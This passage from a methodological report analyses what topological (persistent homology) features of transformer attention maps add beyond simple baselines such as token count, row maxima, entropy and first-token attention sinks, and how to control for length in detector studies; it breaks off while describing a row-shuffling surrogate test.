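When some row maxima are below 0.5, the identity becomes a bound. Linking each token to the earlier token it attends to most still produces a spanning tree, but perhaps not the heaviest one. M is then at least the sum of the row maxima, which gives, for any causal map,

H0 mean ≤ 1 − average row maximum ≤ 1 − first-token mass

The H0 mean is also at least the average share of attention that tokens after the first give to themselves, because the tree's total weight cannot exceed the total attention that tokens give to other tokens.

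The identity fails, for example, in a map with the rows (1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Token 2 attends mostly to itself, and token 3 splits most of its attention equally between tokens 1 and 2. The maximum spanning tree uses both of token 3's links and leaves out the weak link between tokens 1 and 2. The H0 mean is 0.55, between the lower limit of 0.5 and the upper limit of 0.725. In a causal map, H0 can differ from the row maxima only if the tree uses more than one of some token's links to earlier tokens.

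Other constructions have similar limits. If a study averages the two directions, as AlMarri does, the identity becomes H0 mean = 1 − (average row maximum)/2. *Topological Data Analysis for Speech Processing* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2022) also treats the rows of the map as points, and measures the distance between two rows by adding up the absolute differences between their entries. In a causal map the first row is (1, 0, 0, …), so its distance from row i is 2(1 − a_i1). Linking every row to the first shows that this H0 mean is at most 2(1 − first-token mass).

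### What entropy can and cannot fix

Entropy limits the H0 mean through the row maximum. The entropy of row i is the average of −ln a_ij, weighted by the shares themselves, and no term in that average is smaller than −ln of the largest share. The largest share is therefore at least exp(−entropy). If it is not on the diagonal, it is the row maximum. Averaging over the rows preserves the inequality because the exponential function is convex, so

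H0 mean ≤ 1 − exp(−average entropy)

The average must leave out the first row, whose entropy is always zero. This raises the average entropy of the loop-free map from 0.62 to 0.83. The bound is then 0.56, and the H0 mean is 0.33. For the ring map, the average entropy is 0.66, the bound is 0.48 and the H0 mean is 0.28.

Low entropy therefore forces short bars, but bars need not be long when entropy is high. Suppose a token gives half its attention to one other token. The entropy is 0.69 if the other half goes to a single token, and 2.99 if it is spread evenly over 99 tokens. The row maximum is 0.5 in both cases. A study that controls for entropy but not for row maxima could thus find that H0 adds information that the row maxima already contain.

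A head with strong self-attention combines low entropy with long H0 bars, so low entropy alone does not imply short bars. For example, the row (0.1, 0.9) has an entropy of only 0.33. If the largest share were off the diagonal, this would mean that at least 0.72 of the token's attention went to another token. But the token gives just 0.1 to the only other token, so its bar can be as long as 0.9. AlMarri's baseline partly covers this case because it includes each head's average self-attention, along with its entropy, average row maximum and a measure of asymmetry.

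Results from speech recognition illustrate that H0 can closely follow how concentrated attention is. Tulchinskii and colleagues computed the H0 mean for HuBERT, a bidirectional speech model, on angry and sad recordings. In a head that separated the two emotions well, angry speech produced a narrow, concentrated diagonal and a lower H0 mean, while sad speech produced a sparser, noisier pattern and a higher one. Sharper diagonals mean larger row maxima, which would shorten the bars without any change in topology. Their classifier's attention features included both topological statistics and simpler ones, such as the average attention along the longest diagonals, so we cannot tell from its accuracy which kind was responsible.

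### Separators and clusters in BERT

In BERT, [SEP] often receives most of the attention. If every other token gives more than half its attention to a single [SEP], then all links to [SEP] are stronger than 0.5 and all links between other tokens are weaker, so the maximum spanning tree is a star with [SEP] at the centre.

A small correction arises because the weight of a link is the larger of its two directions. [SEP] can give another token more than it receives from that token, but only once, since its row has room for only one share above 0.5. The excess is less than 0.5. If m is the average share that the other tokens give to [SEP], then

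H0 mean = 1 − m − ε, with 0 ≤ ε < 1/(2(n − 1))

The correction ε is below 0.056 for 10 tokens and below 0.004 for 128. It is zero if [SEP] attends mostly to itself.

With two separators, separator mass no longer determines the H0 mean. If every ordinary token gives 0.45 of its attention to each separator, and the separators give each other less than 0.45, the combined mass from ordinary tokens is 0.9 but the H0 mean is 0.55. Each token needs only one link to join the tree, so half the attention to separators has almost no effect on H0. A baseline for such inputs should list the two masses separately or include the row maximum.

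The general bound for causal maps also fails in BERT. Suppose four tokens form two pairs, and each token gives 0.9 of its attention to its partner. The average row maximum is 0.9, so the causal bound would limit the H0 mean to 0.1. But attention between the pairs is at most 0.1, so one bar has a length of at least 0.9 and the H0 mean is at least 0.37. H0 reflects the separation between the clusters, which neither row maxima nor entropy could show. In a causal map, every token's strongest link leads back towards the first token, so strong links cannot leave clusters separate. H0 can therefore add more information in BERT than in GPT-style models, as long as the head is not a star.

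### Strength without destination

If the last row of the loop-free map changes from (0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1), the last token gives 0.6 to the first token instead of the third. Its strongest link is as strong as before, so the H0 bars are still 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. First-token mass rises from 0.53 to 0.67, so this simple baseline distinguishes the two maps, while the H0 barcode is the same for both. As AlMarri notes, the H0 features keep the merger values but not the tokens at the ends of each link.

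This limits what H0 can show about the shape of attention. Kushnareva and colleagues connect two attention patterns with theories of how word meanings change. In "radiation", many connections spread from one centre, like a star. In "concatenation", each meaning leads to the next, like a chain. Cherniavskii and colleagues found both shapes in BERT for the sentence "There is snowing today." A head that attends to [SEP] has a star as its spanning tree, and a head that attends to the next token has a chain. But a star and a chain with links of equal strength have the same H0 barcode. Kushnareva and colleagues also observe that attention for human-written texts concentrates more on the spanning tree, and conclude that the model focuses on the "skeleton" of the sentence. If the tree consists of the tokens' strongest links, the observation means only that tokens in human-written texts give a larger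 share of their attention to one other token, which could be a separator.

H0 can also miss the direction of attention. AlMarri starts with three tokens in a circle that all spread their attention evenly, then has each token give a small amount ε more to the next token and ε less to the previous one. The average attention between each pair stays the same, so all H0 bars keep a length of 2/3, while AlMarri's asymmetry statistic rises from 0 to 4ε/3. Using the larger value in each pair instead of the average would shorten the bars to 2/3 − ε, but they would be the same length if the shift were reversed. Causal maps avoid the problem because attention can only go backwards through the text.

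### The distance to the first-token pattern

The pattern distances, unlike H0, do record where attention goes. For the first-token pattern, let A be the attention map and P the pattern, with ones in the first column and zeros elsewhere. Let s be first-token mass over all n rows, including the first, and let c be the average squared row norm, which is the sum of a_ij² over each row, averaged over rows. The squared entries of A sum to nc, those of P sum to n, and the overlap between the two is ns. The squared difference is therefore nc + n − 2ns. Kushnareva and colleagues divide it by nc + n, which gives

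d² = 1 − 2s/(1 + c)

c is 1 if every token attends to only one token, and 1/k if every token attends evenly to k tokens. The distance d therefore combines first-token mass, s, with concentration, c, and is itself a simple baseline. For the loop-free map, s is 0.65, c is 0.64 and d is 0.46. Redirecting the last token's attention to the first token raises s to 0.75 and leaves c unchanged, so d falls to 0.29.

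The same formula works after a cutoff is applied, with s as the proportion of tokens whose attention to the first token reaches the cutoff and c as the average number of entries per row that reach it. At a cutoff of 0.25, the loop-free map has s = 0.75 and c = 1.25, so the distance is 0.58. For a pattern with k separators, s becomes their combined mass and the 1 in the denominator becomes k. Cherniavskii and colleagues describe normalising by the sum of the two norms instead. The formula then becomes d² = (1 + c − 2s)/(1 + √c)², which still depends only on s and c.

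A study that calls both these distances and barcodes "topological features" could therefore attribute an improvement to homology when it comes from attention to the first token.

### When loops can and cannot appear

Strong links to the first token also prevent loops. Suppose every token's link to the first token is at least as strong as its link to any other token. When an edge appears between two other tokens i and j, the edges from both of them to the first token are already there or appear at the same threshold, so the triangle between i, j and the first token fills at once. Any ring of tokens around the first therefore becomes a set of filled triangles, and H1 is empty at every threshold.

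A head can meet the star condition even when first-token shares are below 0.5. For example, a token can give 0.2 to the first token and spread the rest so thinly that no other link is stronger. The star is still the maximum spanning tree, so the H0 mean is still 1 minus first-token mass. The first-token shares also determine the Betti numbers. At distance threshold d, β0 is one plus the number of later tokens that give the first token less than 1 − d, and β1 on the filled complex is zero. *What are you sinking?* reports characteristic topological signatures across the layers of models with attention sinks. In star-shaped heads, first-token shares alone could produce such signatures.

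Causal attention also limits loops in heads that are not stars. In every loop, the latest token links to two earlier tokens. Both attention shares come from the same row, so the weaker one is at most 0.5. No loop can therefore be born below distance 0.5, and no H1 bar can be longer than 0.5. A larger row maximum tightens the limit. If 0.9 of the latest token's attention goes to one token in the loop, at most 0.1 remains for the other link, and the loop cannot be born before distance 0.9. At attention cutoffs above 0.5, the cycle rank of a causal map is always zero, so it provides no information as a feature.

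BERT has no such limit. If four tokens in a circle each give 0.9 of their attention to the next one, the loop is born at 0.1. The diagonal links have a weight of at most 0.1, so the loop lasts until at least 0.9. H1 statistics from BERT and from a GPT-style model are therefore on different scales, and a threshold chosen for one may be useless for the other. Strong loops may still be uncommon in BERT. In the example from Cherniavskii and colleagues, the next-token head has one loop, which appears only when the attention cutoff falls to 0.05, and the [SEP] head has none.

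### What H1 could add

We can use the ring map to test directly what loops can add. Changing its last row from (0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05) to (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) makes the last token divide its attention between tokens 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 3. Tokens 1 and 2 already have a strong link, so the new triangle fills immediately and the loop disappears. The table compares this "filled map" with the ring map. It also compares the loop-free map with the "star map", the version whose last token attends to the first. Entropies include the first row, as before, and pattern distances apply to the maps without a cutoff.

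| Quantity | Loop-free map | Star map | Ring map | Filled map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0 bars | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.55 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.55 |
| H1 bars | none | none | one, of length 0.35 | none |
| Token count | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attention entropy, mean | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Row maximum, mean | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| First-token mass | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
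| Distance to first-token pattern | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The ring map and the filled map have the same simple baselines, H0 bars and pattern distances, and differ only in H1. When a token divides its attention between other tokens, H1 shows whether those tokens are closely linked to each other. H1 can therefore add information in principle, but whether it does so for a real label has to be tested.

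Even then, persistent homology might not be necessary. For loops of four tokens, one could take each token's two strongest links and check the attention between the two tokens they lead to. This needs no filtration and would separate the ring map from the filled map. Longer loops are harder to capture with a simple check, because whether they survive depends on many links at once.

A second sink can also create many loops that carry little information about the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists strong delimiters and tokens with little meaning as sinks in GPT-style models, as well as the initial tokens. Suppose the first two tokens of a 100-token text are sinks, and each of the other 98 gives 0.45 of its attention to each sink and spreads the rest thinly. If the second sink gives only 0.1 to the first, the graph has 97 loops, all lasting from 0.55 to 0.9. If it gives 0.5, the sinks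 are already linked when the other tokens connect to them, so every triangle fills at once and there are no loops. Changing this one entry of the attention map can therefore change the number of H1 bars from 97 to none, and when the loops do form, their number grows with token count.

An informal experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is partly consistent with the star argument. The blog post *Attention Sinks Play Topologically Important Roles in Current LLM Architecture* (2025) reports that masking the first token created loops in deep layers but destroyed them in earlier ones. Its author warns that the result seems to hold only for the model and prompt used.

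### Why models attend to the first token

An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention although it contains little information. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a common explanation is that the softmax forces each row of attention weights to sum to 1, so a head must assign attention even when no token is relevant to it. The first token often receives this attention.

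The first token's value vector adds little to the head's output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that this vector is much smaller than those of other tokens, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the vector as zero. The output for token i is then the weighted average of the other tokens' values, multiplied by 1 − a_i1, which the paper interprets as an implicit gate. In a star-shaped head, the H0 mean is the average of this gate. The H0 mean therefore measures how active the head is, so a label that correlates with it may be unrelated to how tokens are connected.

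Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks keep a model from mixing information between tokens so much that their representations become too similar. They describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the first token by default but switches sharply to an apostrophe when that is the previous token. If the head gives its target more than 0.5 of its attention in both cases, the H0 bars record only the size of that share, so H0 could miss the switch. First-token mass would fall each time the head switched to the apostrophe. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, propose that sinks bias some heads towards nearby tokens, and show that training choices can suppress sinks without making the model worse at predicting text.

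### First-token mass in current models

In many models, the first token receives enough attention to restrict the barcode severely. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. The proportion was 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. The H0 mean of such a head averages at most about 0.2, by the bound for causal maps. The paper's introduction describes the 405B figure as almost 80% of the attention, but it is a percentage of heads.

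These figures depend on training as well as model size. In models of about 120 million parameters, Barbero and colleagues found essentially no sinks after training on contexts of 128 tokens, and much stronger sinks after training on longer contexts. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that, within a trained model, fewer heads tend to pass a given sink threshold as the input gets longer. First-token mass and token count are therefore likely to be correlated, and a study that controls for only one may still pick up part of the other's effect.

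In *Irminsul*, Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler (2026) measured the total share of attention going to the first 32 tokens. In models with two memory-saving attention designs, this share was about 0.4 to 0.6 even for text that began at position 3,584. The total does not determine the barcode, which also depends on how the tokens divide it. If one token receives a share of 0.6, the bar can be no longer than 0.4. If 32 tokens divide that share evenly, each receives less than 0.02, which alone would allow a bar of about 0.98.

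Gated attention removes much of the need for a sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by values between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. A head can then contribute little without sending its attention to the first token. In a model with 15 billion parameters, average first-token mass fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. The table lists their gate variants. The last column gives the highest H0 mean the bound allows for their figures, averaged over heads.

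| Variant | First-token mass | Highest possible average H0 mean |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.467 | 0.533 |
| Separate gate for every number in the head's output | 0.048 | 0.952 |
| One gate per head | 0.073 | 0.927 |
| Gate shared by all heads | 0.301 | 0.699 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 0.297 | 0.703 |
| Gate that does not depend on the input | 0.364 | 0.636 |
| Gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 | 0.451 | 0.549 |

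The last column gives upper limits. Actual values may be lower because heads without a sink may still concentrate on other tokens, and Qiu and colleagues found that the gate strengthened attention to individual tokens in the final layer. But the limit for the ungated model is so low that a change of architecture alone could shift H0 features more than many differences between texts do.

The gate also changes what a barcode can reveal about a head. It acts after the attention weights have combined the value vectors (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*), so the attention map does not record the gate's value. In Qiu and colleagues' most effective variant, that value averages only 0.116, and a barcode may therefore describe connections whose effect the gate almost eliminates. In an ungated star-shaped head, by contrast, the H0 mean measures the head's activity directly.

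Kim and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next uses gated attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that 24 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 also use it, while the other 69 use linear attention and have no softmax attention map from which to build a barcode. The effect of gating may depend on scale, since the same paper reports failing to reproduce it in models of about one million parameters.

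Another design gives each head a learned sink that is not a token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that such a sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The final model does not include the learned sink. Such a sink can turn a low H0 mean into a high one without changing what the head does. If every later token gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token, the H0 mean is at most 0.2. If the same 0.8 goes to a learned sink outside the graph, only 0.2 remains for links between tokens, and the H0 mean is at least 0.8. Rescaling each row to sum to 1, as AlMarri does for BERT, would remove the learned sink's share from the map.

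## Measuring added information over simple baselines

In theory, token count, row maxima and first-token mass can determine much of a barcode. Experiments are needed to find out whether they also explain why a barcode predicts a real label. Researchers can test this by training one classifier on the simple baselines S and another on both S and the topological features T. Both classifiers learn from the same training texts and predict the labels of the same held-out texts.

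Log loss and AUROC are both suitable for measuring added information. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that a classifier gave to the correct label, so it falls when features add information. On balanced data, a classifier that always answers 50% has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks the texts, and it rises when features add information. Calculations below without a named source are original to this report.

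### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) generalised this comparison in *Conditional probing*. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. Researchers had commonly trained one probe on the vectors and another on a baseline, then subtracted the scores. That penalises the vectors for lacking information the baseline already has. Suppose the baseline is the word itself, and the vectors encode part of speech only for words that could be more than one. Few words are ambiguous in this way, so the vectors would score below the baseline even though all their information is new. Conditional probing avoids this by comparing a probe trained on the baseline alone with one trained on the baseline and the vectors together.

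With log loss as the score, the difference between the two probes estimates

I_V(T → Y | S) = H_V(Y | S) − H_V(Y | S, T)

V is the family of classifiers a study allows, and H_V is the lowest expected log loss the family can reach from the given inputs. If V contains every possible function, the formula becomes the conditional mutual information I(Y; T | S). A restricted family can give a different value. For example, a logistic regression may reach a lower loss with the H0 mean of uniform attention as an input, even though token count alone determines that mean.

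The baseline also has to be a short list of statistics. A barcode is a deterministic function of the text and the model, so it would add no information for an unrestricted classifier that already had the whole text.

Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on ELMo, an early language model with two contextual layers. Subtracting the word embeddings' score from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline came from information that the word embeddings already contained.

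*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) still compares separate scores. It subtracts the strongest baseline's score from the best probe's score and counts the probe as evidence of internal information only if the difference is positive. However, a negative difference does not show that the probe adds nothing to the baseline.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applies the nested comparison to Othello-GPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Earlier studies had read the state of the board from the model's internal vectors. Garg's baseline records which player placed each disc but ignores the flips that change a disc's colour. Adding the vectors to this baseline does not improve accuracy for the labels black, white and empty (0.768 without them, 0.767 with them), but it raises accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989 for the labels mine, theirs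 and empty.

### An example with two lengths

Suppose a detector has to separate human-written from machine-written texts. The human-written texts average 100 tokens and the machine-written ones 120, and both lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. A random machine-written text is longer than a random human-written one with probability Φ(20/(20√2)) = 0.76, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Token count alone therefore has an AUROC of 0.76.

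If the model spreads its attention evenly, the H0 sum and the H0 mean both rise with every extra token. They rank the texts exactly as token count does, so each has the same AUROC as token count, 0.76, which a paper could report as a topological signal. Among texts of the same length, every barcode is identical, so the AUROC is 0.5.

We now add an invented "loop score" that does contain new information. Its average is half a standard deviation higher for machine-written texts, and within each class it is independent of length. The log losses in the table assume the best possible classifier.

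| Inputs | AUROC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Token count | 0.760 | 0.582 |
| H0 mean of even attention | 0.760 | 0.582 |
| Token count and H0 mean | 0.760 | 0.582 |
| Loop score | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| Token count and loop score | 0.785 | 0.557 |

When the two are scored separately, the loop score's AUROC is 0.12 lower than token count's. The nested comparison shows that the loop score still adds 0.025 to the AUROC, while the H0 mean adds nothing. Among texts of equal length, the loop score alone has an AUROC of 0.638. The 0.025 gain and the within-length AUROC measure the same information on different scales, so one paper's gain is not comparable with another paper's within-length AUROC.

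The size of a gain also depends on how much room the baseline leaves for improvement. If the two average lengths were three standard deviations apart instead of one, token count would have an AUROC of 0.983, and the same loop score would add only 0.001. Garg proposes dividing the gain by the headroom, which is the difference between what the baseline predicts and what the full input could predict. In one experiment with a small transformer, a shift in the data cut the gain in explained variance from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom also shrank, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the model's vectors captured about 95% of the headroom both times. Nobody knows the upper limit for attention features, but differences in headroom still matter when a study compares gains between data sets.

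### Ways to control for length

Adding token count as a predictor uses every text and extends easily to attention entropy and the other baselines. Most alternatives compare only texts of similar length. For each alternative, the table gives the AUROC that token count would still have in the example.

| Control | AUROC of token count afterwards | Texts lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | None |
| Length quartiles | 0.63 in the shortest and longest quarters, 0.56 in the two middle ones | None |
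| Only texts of 100 to 120 tokens | 0.58 | 66% |
| Pairs of exactly equal length | 0.50 | At least 38% of each class |
| Truncation to the first 80 tokens | 0.50 | 16% of human-written and 2% of machine-written texts, plus everything after token 80 |

Partial correlation removes the linear effect of length from both the feature and the label, then correlates what remains. Li, Wu and Cui (2026) use it in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, where they predict how many separate statements human annotators find in a sentence. Token count correlates with the human count at 0.810, higher than two of their three probes on sentence embeddings (0.768 and 0.789). After controlling for length, the probes still correlate with the human count at 0.40 to 0.49, but token count no longer does. The correlation for a rule-based counter of ideas drops from 0.659 to −0.179.

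Li and colleagues also test 2,341 pairs of sentences with the same token count but different human counts. The probes order 67% to 71% of these pairs correctly, compared with 42% for the rule-based counter and 50% for chance. For a label with two classes, this measure is the AUROC restricted to pairs of equal length.

A partial correlation can also hold the wrong variable fixed. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) detects wrong answers from how strongly a model's probability concentrates on one candidate for the answer's first token. To check whether this confidence only tracks answer length, Gabriel and Wang hold correctness fixed instead of length. The correlation between confidence and length then shrinks from about −0.14 to about −0.03 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, but stays near −0.18 on TriviaQA for two of the three models.

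This is somewhat relevant, but it does not measure how well confidence predicts correctness among answers of equal length. If a feature is independent of length among correct answers and, separately, among wrong ones, its evidence adds to the evidence from length, as with the loop score. However, a correlation near zero rules out only a linear relationship, and a model with both inputs would test this more directly. Gabriel and Wang run that kind of test on a different pair of signals and find that adding the agreement among ten sampled answers to first-token confidence raises the AUROC by 0.021 on average.

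A related method subtracts from each feature the part that length predicts and trains the detector on the remainder. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, warn that researchers should estimate this correction on the training data only, and that a very flexible correction can delete real signal. The subtraction can also leave information about length in the feature, because removing the average trend from the H0 mean does not remove its wider scatter in short texts.

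Results stratified by length are easy to report, but length still varies within each stratum. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) stratifies results for the Latent Critic, a small trained add-on to a frozen language model that flags tool calls containing details the user never gave. Its AUROC is between 0.955 and 0.980 across four length quartiles, and it beats a separate judge model in each. The longest quartile runs from 174 to 854 characters, which is wide enough for length to matter within it. But the proportion of hallucinated calls rises only from 45% in the shortest quartile to 70% in the longest, so the remaining length variation could hardly produce an AUROC of 0.955. The longest tenth contains only 31 calls, too few to tell which detector does better.

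Stratifying the data can also show what length is a proxy for. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked six vision-language models questions about chest X-rays. Predicting hallucination from answer length alone gives an AUROC of 0.843, and adding stated confidence, question type and case complexity raises it only to 0.858. Within question types, however, the AUROC for length alone is 0.789 for diagnostic reasoning, 0.645 for open descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions. Answers average 1,876 characters for diagnostic questions and 299 for yes-or-no questions, and the generative models hallucinate far more often on the diagnostic ones. Length therefore predicts hallucination partly because it indicates the type of question.

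The order of a nested comparison also matters. In Wang and Li, adding the other inputs to length gives a gain of 0.015, but this does not measure how much length would add to the other inputs. It is also unclear why the length-only model does so well. A logistic regression on one input preserves that input's ranking, so its AUROC should match that of raw length, which the paper reports as only 0.782 across all models. The two figures may come from different subsets of the answers.

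Matching removes the leftover variation but changes which texts the result describes. In the example, matched texts come mostly from the range where the two classes overlap, so very short human-written texts and very long machine-written ones drop out. Chyzhyk and colleagues match only the test set, selecting cases so that the label and the confounding variable are independent, and train on the rest. A detector may still learn to use length, but this no longer helps it on the test set. A study can check whether any of these methods worked. After each correction, *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* tests whether the confounding variables still predict the label and whether the brain features still predict the confounding variables.

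### Truncation in causal models and in BERT

Truncation gives every text the same number of tokens, and in a causal model it takes almost no extra computation. In every layer, the vector for token i depends only on tokens 1 to i, so deleting everything after token m leaves the queries and keys of the first m tokens unchanged. Their attention weights also stay the same, because the causal mask already gave later tokens zero weight. The attention map of the truncated text is therefore the first m rows and columns of the full map, and one run of the model on a text of n tokens is enough to compute a feature at every length up to n.

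BERT has to process the shortened text again. Its tokens attend in both directions, so the deleted tokens received some of the attention and influenced the remaining tokens' vectors. Cropping the original attention map would leave rows that sum to less than 1. Rescaling those rows would not reproduce the attention that deeper layers compute for the shortened text, and the cropped map would also lack the final [SEP].

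In both cases, though, the label may depend on the tokens that were cut. An answer can be accurate for its first 80 tokens and cite a made-up source after that. In hallucination detection, the attention map usually begins with the prompt, so the first 80 tokens may contain little or none of the answer. It would be better to keep a fixed number of answer tokens and compare several answers to the same prompt.

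### What makes the comparison fair

Even a nested comparison can favour the topological features if the baseline is too weak. The baseline should at least include attention entropy, row maxima and first-token mass, computed in the same heads and layers as the barcodes. An average over all heads is a noisy measure of any single head, and noise in a control variable can make the topological features seem to add information that the control would have captured if measured accurately.

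*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 days, the two correlate at 0.49. The correlation falls to −0.02 after controlling for recorded temperature, but only to 0.33 after controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt. Over 10,000 repetitions using the ratings, the false link remained significant 92% of the time. A larger sample makes this error more likely because it gives the model more power to detect the confounding that the noisy ratings missed.

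Measuring text length imprecisely can also make a feature appear to add information. Suppose a study controls for word count, which tracks the token count with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 tokens. In the example with two lengths, the baseline's AUROC falls to 0.736. Adding the H0 mean of even attention brings it back to 0.760, because that feature contains the exact token count. This apparent gain of 0.024 is almost as large as the loop score's real gain. Studies should therefore use the model's own tokenizer and count exactly the tokens in the attention map.

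A study that selects heads for the topological features should select heads for the baseline by the same procedure, without using the test labels. Suppose none of BERT-base's 144 heads contains information about the label, their scores are independent, and the test set has 100 texts per class. The best head would still have an AUROC of about 0.61 on average. Comparing that head with a baseline averaged over all heads would show a large gain by chance alone.

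The baseline and the topological model should also have similar numbers of features. Ten barcode statistics from each of 144 heads give 1,440 inputs, while a length baseline has only token count. A model with 1,440 inputs can approximate complicated functions of length, and it can also overfit. Li and colleagues report that their pilot study used 48 sentences and far more dimensions. Memorising labels improved its cross-validation scores, and the results looked plausible. A larger study with a separate test set reversed all three of the pilot's conclusions, and Li and colleagues retracted the pilot's regression results. Adding entropy, row maxima and first-token mass for every head to token count would give the baseline 433 inputs, a much closer match.

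Equal tuning means giving both models the same training texts, search over settings and effort. For example, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained the rival judge on the same 16,000 examples as the Latent Critic, with the same adapter size, learning rate, number of passes and output format. In a nested comparison, using one penalty on large weights for all inputs can hide a real gain, because adding many weak topological features can force the penalty up and weaken the baseline inputs too.

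The baseline must also capture nonlinear effects. Suppose both classes average 110 tokens, but one has a standard deviation of 10 and the other of 30. Very short and very long texts then belong mostly to the second class. A logistic regression on token count n has an AUROC of 0.5, because its score can only rise or fall steadily with length. If it also receives the H0 mean of uniform bidirectional attention, 1 − 1/n, it can combine n and 1/n into a U-shaped curve, and its AUROC rises to about 0.8. Adding n² instead would work as well, so the improvement doesn't show that the topological feature adds information beyond length.

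Garg deals with this by fitting linear models, neural networks and boosted decision trees to the baseline, and recommends reporting a series of increasingly rich baselines. For Othello-GPT, a nonlinear probe captured 72% of the headroom above the simplest description of the moves, but only 45% of the headroom above the richest. A similar series for attention could begin with token count, then add attention entropy, then the mean and variance of the row maxima, and finally the attention mass on the first token and separators. Shuffled or random attention maps can serve as a further check.

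Uncertainty has to be estimated for the difference between the two models, since both are scored on the same texts. A paired bootstrap resamples the texts repeatedly, scores both models on each resample and records the difference. In the study by Li and colleagues, the 95% interval is 0.776 to 0.840 for token count and 0.723 to 0.803 for the smaller Qwen probe. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the paired difference, −0.081 to −0.006, excludes zero. A paired comparison can also weaken a claim that one method is better. First-token confidence had a higher AUROC than the agreement of sampled answers in all six of Gabriel and Wang's comparisons, but the difference was significant in only three.

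### The case against controlling for length

All these controls treat length as a nuisance, which is sometimes a mistake. A model that does not know an answer may invent detail, which makes the answer longer and changes the barcode. Length would then be a step between hallucination and the barcode, and holding it fixed would remove part of the effect that the detector is supposed to find. Chyzhyk and colleagues acknowledge that a confounding variable can mediate an association in this way. Length could plausibly also lead to hallucination, since a longer answer makes more statements that could be wrong. In either case, length is legitimate evidence for a detector.

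Wang and Li recommend using answer length as an easily computed trigger for human review. In their data, answers with hallucinations average 1,297 characters, while those without average 402. Flagging every answer above 745 characters catches 69% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 11% of the others.

Controlling for length can even create a misleading association. An answer may be long because the question asks for a lot or because the model is making things up, so among equally long answers, those to questions that ask for little are more likely to contain fabrications. A feature that only tracks how much the question asks for could therefore add information beyond length without measuring fabrication.

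So the objection has force, but how much it rescues depends on the claim.

| Claim about the topological features | Does it survive if length explains the result? | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| They detect hallucinations in this data set | Yes | Chance |
| They will work elsewhere | Only where hallucination and length are related in the same way | New data with different answer lengths |
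| They are worth computing | No | Token count alone against token count with the features |
| They show something about the model's internal state | No | Baselines that anyone can read from the text |
| They show how attention is arranged between tokens | No | All the simple baselines together |

A useful detector may rely partly on length, but a token count would then do the same job with less computation. Chyzhyk and colleagues make the same point about brain scans, which are useless for predicting a disease if they only recover a patient's age. The detector's accuracy would also depend on the setting. An instruction to answer briefly could break the link between length and made-up content, and in *HalluCXR* length did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

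The objection does not support claims about internal structure, because longer answers would lengthen the bars even in a model with evenly spread attention. Unlike answer length, attention entropy and first-token mass do describe the model, so a study needs to control for them only if it claims that the arrangement of attention also matters.

A feature that adds information beyond simple baselines may still not measure the property being studied. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for signs that a model reasons without writing its reasoning down. The entropy of the model's outputs remains associated with the reasoning condition after controlling for output length, response time and two other behavioural measures (p = 0.028). The paper concludes that entropy adds information beyond length, but does not conclude that entropy directly measures internal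 reasoning.

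## Surrogate attention maps that preserve simple statistics

Regression and matching compare different texts, whereas a surrogate test works with a single attention map. It makes altered copies of the map that keep chosen statistics and scramble the rest, computes the barcode of each copy, and checks whether the real map's barcode is unusual compared with theirs. If it isn't, the test gives no evidence that the barcode contains information beyond the preserved statistics. The review *A roadmap for the computation of persistent homology* describes comparing a barcode with the output of a null model as common in topological data analysis. The shuffle described next is original to this report, as are all calculations without a named source.

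### Shuffling the rows of a causal map

For a causal map of n tokens, the procedure has four steps.

1. In each row i, leave the first-token share a_i1 and the diagonal entry a_ii where they are.
2. Put the entries between them, a_i2 to a_i,i−1, in random order, and draw a new order for every row.
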